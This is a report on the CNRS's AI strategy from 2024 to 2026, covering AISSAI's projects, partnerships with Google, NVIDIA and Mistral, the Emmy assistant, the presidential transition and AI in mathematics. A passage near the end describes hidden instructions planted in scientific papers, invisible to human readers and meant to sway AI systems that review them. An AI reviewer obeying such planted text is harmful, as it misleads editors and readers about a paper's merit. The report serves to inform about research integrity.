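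In a test on 1,000 simulated cells, only scPRINT recovered meaningful links between genes. But the simulation used a network of known links, and the team suggested that the model had learned these common links from its training data. This is useful for recovering established biology, but it is weaker evidence that the model can find new links. One version of scPRINT also used half of the reference links to choose which attention weights to read, an advantage most other methods did not have. The predicted links are best treated as hypotheses to test by experiment.

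In *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026), another group describes a new model and reuses scPRINT's procedure for testing gene networks. In *Panoramic modelling of single-cell transcriptomes at scale with CellNet* (2026), CellNet's developers report that it predicted gene activity in bonobos and chickens better than scPRINT-2, the successor to scPRINT. This result does not show which model is better at finding gene networks, which is a different task.

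AstroCLIP applies a similar approach to images of galaxies and their spectra, which show how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. The model learns to give an image and a spectrum similar numerical descriptions when they come from the same galaxy. Researchers can then use these descriptions to search for similar galaxies, classify their shapes or estimate their redshift, the stretching of light that indicates distance. According to *AstroCLIP* (2023), the descriptions from spectra kept most of the spectra's information about redshift, and the descriptions from images kept most of the images' information about shape.

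AISSAI presents scPRINT and AstroCLIP as examples of AI in genomics and physics, but does not say that it supported either. It does present DeepFaune, which identifies animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, as part of its own work. In its August 2024 slides, AISSAI (2024) put DeepFaune under its "projects incubator", which includes doctoral and postdoctoral funding and the programme of AI engineers. The centre does not specify whether it gave DeepFaune money, an engineer's time or something else.

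### The objection from scale

Sceptics can accept that AI is useful to biologists and astronomers and still doubt the second half of the slogan. Recent progress in AI came mostly from larger models, more data, faster processors and better engineering, and much less from theories borrowed from other sciences. AISSAI's own material supports this. The web page for its 2026 opening conference, on AISSAI's supercomputing programme, calls large computing infrastructures "instrumental in the progress of AI". The centre's 2025 slides include a timeline of eleven advances in AI, from the perceptron of 1957 to diffusion models. The timeline omits the Hopfield network, and only diffusion models came directly from physics, though some of the other advances have roots in mathematics or neuroscience.

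Jesse Thaler, from AISSAI's advisory board, said in MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) that science can improve AI by shaping its basic methods, setting problems that lead to new algorithms, and explaining how AI systems work. As an example of the second, he said particle physicists need algorithms fast enough to process collisions as they happen, and have found these algorithms useful elsewhere. The interview's introduction draws a comparison with steam engines, which engineers built before thermodynamics made it possible to use them fully.

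The objection accounts well for how AI became so capable. Physics supplied the original idea for diffusion models, but they needed large datasets and a great deal of computing to become good. The objection is a weaker answer to Atif and Legris's complaint about missing theory and rising energy use, because making models larger does not explain them and usually increases the energy they need. The work on diffusion models best supports Thaler's third kind of contribution, explanation.

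A public research body also has a practical reason to choose this kind of work. At a March 2026 event where Fadili was on a panel, participants discussed the risks of a few organisations controlling computing power, according to Sorbonne Université. Academic laboratories that cannot afford to train the largest models can still study small ones, as long as the results carry over to larger ones. It is not yet clear whether the diffusion result does, because the largest network that Bonnaire and colleagues tested had 16 million parameters, far fewer than commercial image generators have.

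## Generative AI, outside partners and a change of president, 2024–2026

The CNRS's 2024–2028 contract with the state again lists six challenges, but "Generative AI for science" replaces the previous contract's broader challenge on AI as a whole. Generative models produce new text, images, molecules or other data that resemble their training data. The CNRS wanted its researchers to use them in every field. Most of the companies that train the largest models are American, so the CNRS also had to decide how far to rely on foreign firms.

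### From analysing data to proposing hypotheses

Fadili explained the change to the CNRS just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. He said AI had been in the strategy since 2019 as a challenge for science and society, but generative AI and foundation models had opened a new stage. Researchers could use them to form hypotheses and to explore new materials, molecules or physical models, and scholars in the humanities could create scenarios, "rather than just processing existing data".

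In chemistry, for example, a conventional machine learning program might predict whether a given molecule will bind to a protein. A generative model trained on known molecules can propose ones that nobody has made. Chemists still have to discard the unstable candidates, calculate the properties of the others and test a few in the laboratory.

The 2019 contract already included the idea of programs that would suggest new hypotheses, so the break with it is less sharp than Fadili's account implies. In 2019, however, this was one clause in a challenge that also covered responsible AI, its effects on society and its regulation. Judging by its title and Fadili's description, the new challenge is about AI as a research tool and includes little of the second half of AISSAI's slogan, science for AI.

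Progress was slow at first, and in February 2025 the CNRS still called the 2024–2028 contract "upcoming". That November, Donini (2025) reported in *AI for Science* that a year of discussions in all disciplines had led the CNRS to start preparing a roadmap for a generative AI platform for research. He did not say whether the platform would offer models, data or computing time. Meanwhile, IN2P3 was drawing up its own AI strategy.

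The CNRS could use the summit to present both AI for science and science for AI. It helped to organise a conference called "AI, Science and Society", which the Institut Polytechnique de Paris hosted on 6 and 7 February 2025. The CNRS said that researchers from Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Google DeepMind would attend, along with two French ministers. Fadili sat on the scientific committee and was to moderate a session on the mathematics of machine learning, an example of science for AI. Another session dealt with generative AI. Fadili hoped that the conference would help to shape AI "aligned with humanity's values and priorities" by drawing on all disciplines.

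### Google, NVIDIA and Mistral

Google gave the CNRS Foundation 1 million euros, which AISSAI used for 18-month postdoctoral fellowships. Each project had to combine AI with another science and involve at least two laboratories and two CNRS institutes. AISSAI says it received 55 applications for six planned posts. The centre shortlisted 25, consulted international experts and chose six projects in December 2024, with three in reserve. Additional money allowed it to fund eight, or about one application in seven. Donini's slides from late 2024 list five posts, so AISSAI may have already raised the planned number from five to six.

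The number of applications suggests that researchers had few other ways to pay for such projects, though it was also partly due to the institutes' targeted campaign to attract candidates. Google researchers work with the CNRS teams on some of the projects, but AISSAI does not say whether the company had any role in choosing them.

The million-euro donation was substantial on the scale of the two institutes that oversee AISSAI. *Une année avec le CNRS*, the annual report for 2025 (Lerolle, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), shows that the mathematics institute spent 11 million euros on research apart from salaries and the computer science institute 29 million. The CNRS's annual budget is much larger, at 4.16 billion euros, but most of it goes to salaries.

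The agreement with NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the processors used to train AI, is vaguer. Donini mentioned a memorandum of understanding from July 2024 and discussions with the company's AI technology centre, perhaps about expertise and training. The CNRS has not published a sum. The CNRS already depended on NVIDIA well before the memorandum. Its supercomputer, Jean Zay, now has about 4,000 graphics processors, all from NVIDIA, and can perform 126 million billion operations a second, nine times as many as in its first configuration.

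On 17 December 2025 the CNRS gave its employees access to Emmy, a conversational assistant for everyday use from the Paris company Mistral AI. The stated aim was to provide a secure tool, according to *CNRS Launches a Secure Generative AI Tool with Mistral AI*, a notice from iSm2, a chemistry laboratory in Marseille. Boucaud (2026) describes Emmy as a version of Mistral's commercial assistant, Le Chat, in *CNRS AI chat*, a set of notes from a discussion at a Paris physics laboratory. Mistral guarantees that it will keep staff's documents confidential and will not train its models on them.

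Emmy was also the only AI chat that the CNRS authorised, apart from those run by French universities. This ruled out ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

### The case for sovereignty and its costs

The CNRS gives two reasons for reducing the number of digital services it offers: sovereignty and a more coherent set of tools. The sovereignty argument is strong for chatbots, because researchers paste unpublished results, grant applications and referee reports into them, and a foreign supplier could change its terms or come under pressure from its government. A donation for fellowships does not carry the same risk, since no confidential data need leave the laboratory. The CNRS can therefore accept Google's money and forbid Google's chatbot without contradicting itself. Its dependence on NVIDIA's chips is harder to reconcile with sovereignty, because using a French assistant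 does not remove that dependence.

The ban also has drawbacks, which are greater for a physicist who writes analysis code all day than for a colleague who wants help with a letter. In February 2026 Emmy did not include coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, and staff could not connect their own programs to it. Participants in Boucaud's discussion complained that the CNRS forbade the foreign tools without offering a replacement. At a hearing of the parliamentary science office that April, Patrick Pérez, head of the Paris AI laboratory Kyutai, said that such agents had upended software development within a year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*, 2026).

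Another limitation is that CNRS employees make up only about 30 per cent of the permanent staff in the joint laboratories. The CNRS pays for its own employees, and Boucaud reports that it expects university staff to ask their universities for a similar tool. Two members of the same team may therefore have different assistants, or one may have none. The research ministry was trying to fill this gap, and in April 2025 it had asked Amue, an agency that provides shared services to universities, to prepare a "sovereign, secure and responsible" solution. According to Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026), the resulting trial was to include Le Chat and give users' own programs direct access to one of Mistral's models.

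Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, deputy head of Inria for science, suggested a different way to reduce dependence. He told the April hearing that France could protect itself by finding alternatives to the current "gigantism" in data and computing. Robotics teams, for example, can use less data by combining it with what physicists already know about motion. This is an argument for science for AI on grounds of sovereignty as well as knowledge, but it is a long-term one that doesn't help a laboratory that needs a coding assistant today.

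### Petit on AI after 2024

Emmy and the agreements with Google and NVIDIA all date from Petit's presidency, but he said little about AI in public in these years. His clearest remark came after he had left, in the foreword to *Le CNRS à VivaTech 2026* (Landurant and Robert, 2026), a press kit for a technology fair that June. Signing as former president, he named AI, quantum technology and electronics among the key technologies that France and Europe had to master to stay competitive. He argued that European sovereignty required ambitious basic research that was open to the world and engaged in innovation. He presented AI as an industrial asset and did not discuss its risks or how governments should regulate it.

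Two longer texts dealt with trust in science. In July 2025, Petit (2025) argued in *Et pourtant la confiance* that people can trust science because scientists organise doubt by checking one another's evidence and accepting a result only if it survives. He wanted schools to teach children to question sources, and said that checking them had never been so easy. He did not mention AI. In 2018 he had warned deputies that anyone could forge an image or a soundtrack. By 2025 generative AI had made such forgeries much easier to make and could also invent plausible references, so his optimism about checking sources needed at least some qualification.

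His editorial in the 2025 annual report defended science against political attacks, above all in the United States, and again left AI out. In the same report, however, Alain Schuhl, the deputy chief executive for science, said that generative AI was worsening the overproduction of scientific papers.

The CNRS's *Quand l'IA menace l'édifice des connaissances scientifiques*, from September 2026, described invented data and hidden instructions in papers. The instructions are invisible to human readers and meant to influence the AI systems that review the papers. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, finds some of the culprits because they forget to delete phrases such as "As an AI", but this catches only careless authors. The CNRS's answer was open science and research integrity.

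The CNRS also has a stated duty to explain AI to the public. AISSAI and Donini both wrote in their slides that scientific organisations have a responsibility to help policymakers and the public understand AI's "implications, benefits and possible risks". This fits Petit's frequent argument that the CNRS should speak to the public about science in general, but he did not apply that argument to AI in his published remarks from this period.

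### Four months without a president

Petit's term ended on 8 February 2026. The state had first set 5 January as the deadline for applications to succeed him, then extended it to 20 February, which made a gap inevitable. President Macron proposed Thierry Dauxois on 21 May. The deputies backed him by 21 votes to none, with three blank votes, invalid votes or abstentions, and Macron appointed him on 10 June.

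Dauxois, a physicist, had run CNRS Physics since July 2021 and had taken part in the CNRS's senior management throughout Petit's second term. According to the CNRS (2026), he works on statistical and nonlinear physics, including ocean waves. He told the deputies that Petit's record on international work and innovation was "fantastic" but that his relations with universities had sometimes been difficult.

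Dauxois's main warning was that the CNRS's financial sustainability was now in danger. The rapporteur, Maxime Michelet, had just praised its finances, citing the national audit office's figure of 1.4 billion euros in reserves at the end of 2023. Dauxois replied that the part not earmarked for particular projects had disappeared in 24 months. He explained that CNRS researchers had won about a billion euros in European and national grants, but that the president could not spend that money on anything else. The 500 million euros meant to cover overheads had gone towards the state's savings.

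The accounts for 2025 support him, since the CNRS spent 4.32 billion euros against an income of 4.16 billion. On 13 March 2026, during the vacancy, it adopted a budget that cut laboratory funding. Laboratory directors and committee chairs from all disciplines protested in a statement by the Comité national de la recherche scientifique (2026). Dauxois ruled out a hiring freeze. He said that a year's permanent recruits cost about 40 million euros, so a freeze would save little compared with the 500 million and would soon force laboratories to close.

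In his programme, he put AI first among six fields that he thought would decide scientific and economic power. The others were quantum technology, new materials, climate and biodiversity, biology and the brain, and societies in transition. The deputy Delphine Lingemann asked what principles and guarantees of reliability he would set for AI in research. According to the Assemblée nationale, he said that guarantees existed but did not name any.

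He called a researcher who uses AI an "augmented researcher". He also warned that AI uses a great deal of energy, encourages addiction and can lead people to stop thinking for themselves. He mentioned an idea from a discussion at the parliamentary science office, that people, perhaps even schoolchildren, might work one week with AI and the next without it.

These concerns are more specific than Petit's, and two of the three are about what happens to the user even when nobody intends harm. But like Petit in 2018, Dauxois did not raise the possibility that an AI system might act in ways its designers did not want.

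### Seven institutes instead of ten

Dauxois told parliament that the boundaries between disciplines had shifted in 25 years and that he would propose replacing the ten institutes with seven. He argued that having fewer institutes would make it easier to work across disciplines. He named the disciplines involved only after taking office. Clavey (2026) reports in *Maths, informatique et astronomie* that the plan would merge mathematics with computer science, physics with engineering, and astronomy with nuclear and particle physics. Dauxois wanted approval before the end of 2026.

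For AISSAI, the first merger matters most because it would put the centre under a single institute. This would simplify its administration but make it look more like it belongs to one department, when its purpose is to serve all of them. The steering committee's membership would also have to change.

The merger would also change the effect of AISSAI's call rules. The Google fellowships required projects to involve two institutes. A project by a mathematician and a computer scientist met that condition, but after the merger it would not unless a third discipline took part. The programme on the two infinites brought together particle physicists and cosmologists, who might soon belong to the same institute. If Dauxois is right that larger institutes will break down silos, they will do part of AISSAI's work, and the centre could concentrate on linking more distant disciplines, such as history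 and computer science.

There are reasons to doubt that they will do much of it. Dauxois said he did not expect to change the sections, the disciplinary committees that recruit researchers and follow their careers. A young mathematician who works on biology would still have to convince other mathematicians. In February 2026, before his appointment, the Conseil scientifique du CNRS's *Enquête du Conseil scientifique auprès des directrices et directeurs d'unités* (2026) recommended simpler links between institutes and support for local initiatives, neither of which requires mergers.

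No decision on AISSAI seems to have become public since June, and larger questions about the CNRS may delay one. The government wants to merge the IRD, a research institute for development, into the CNRS. A confidential report by the national audit office proposed moving thousands of researchers from the national research bodies to universities, according to La Lettre's *Inserm, CNRS, Inria* (2026). The research minister ruled out turning these bodies into mere funding agencies, but the academics' union SNESUP (2026) expected a fight before the 2027 presidential election. Clavey reports that Dauxois wants to reorganise the CNRS quickly to protect it before that election, which the far-right Rassemblement National could win.

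### From olympiad medals to open conjectures

AISSAI's November 2025 slides included a page on AI in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a version of Gemini had reached gold a year later. Olympiad problems already have known solutions, but the slides also mentioned AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, which had produced original results by improving on some of the best mathematical constructions then known.

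Within a year this picture was out of date. In June 2026, Dauxois told the deputies about a conjecture by Paul Erdős that AI had just helped resolve. This was probably the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved that May. He said a brilliant researcher had asked the right question and the AI had then found a link with a distant part of mathematics, so he did not think this meant the end of mathematicians.

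Dauxois also told the deputies that only very well-trained people could tell what is a theorem from what is not. Software can do much of that work. AlphaProof, for example, writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People must still check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, and they need training to understand why the proof works or decide what to ask next. Mechanical proof checking is close to formal methods, the field where Petit made his career, and it lets mathematicians rely on a proof even if they cannot explain how the AI found it.

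Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A biologist needs an experiment to test a hypothesis, and a climate scientist may need years of observations. If AI makes hypotheses easy to generate, testing them may become the bottleneck.

This matters for the CNRS's generative AI challenge, which Fadili justified largely by the new ideas it would produce. Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne Université, raised a related concern at the April hearing that research might come to rely mainly on processing data, with less human understanding of the phenomena. More hypotheses will help the CNRS only if its laboratories can test them, and the budget it adopted in March 2026 gave those laboratories less money to do so.
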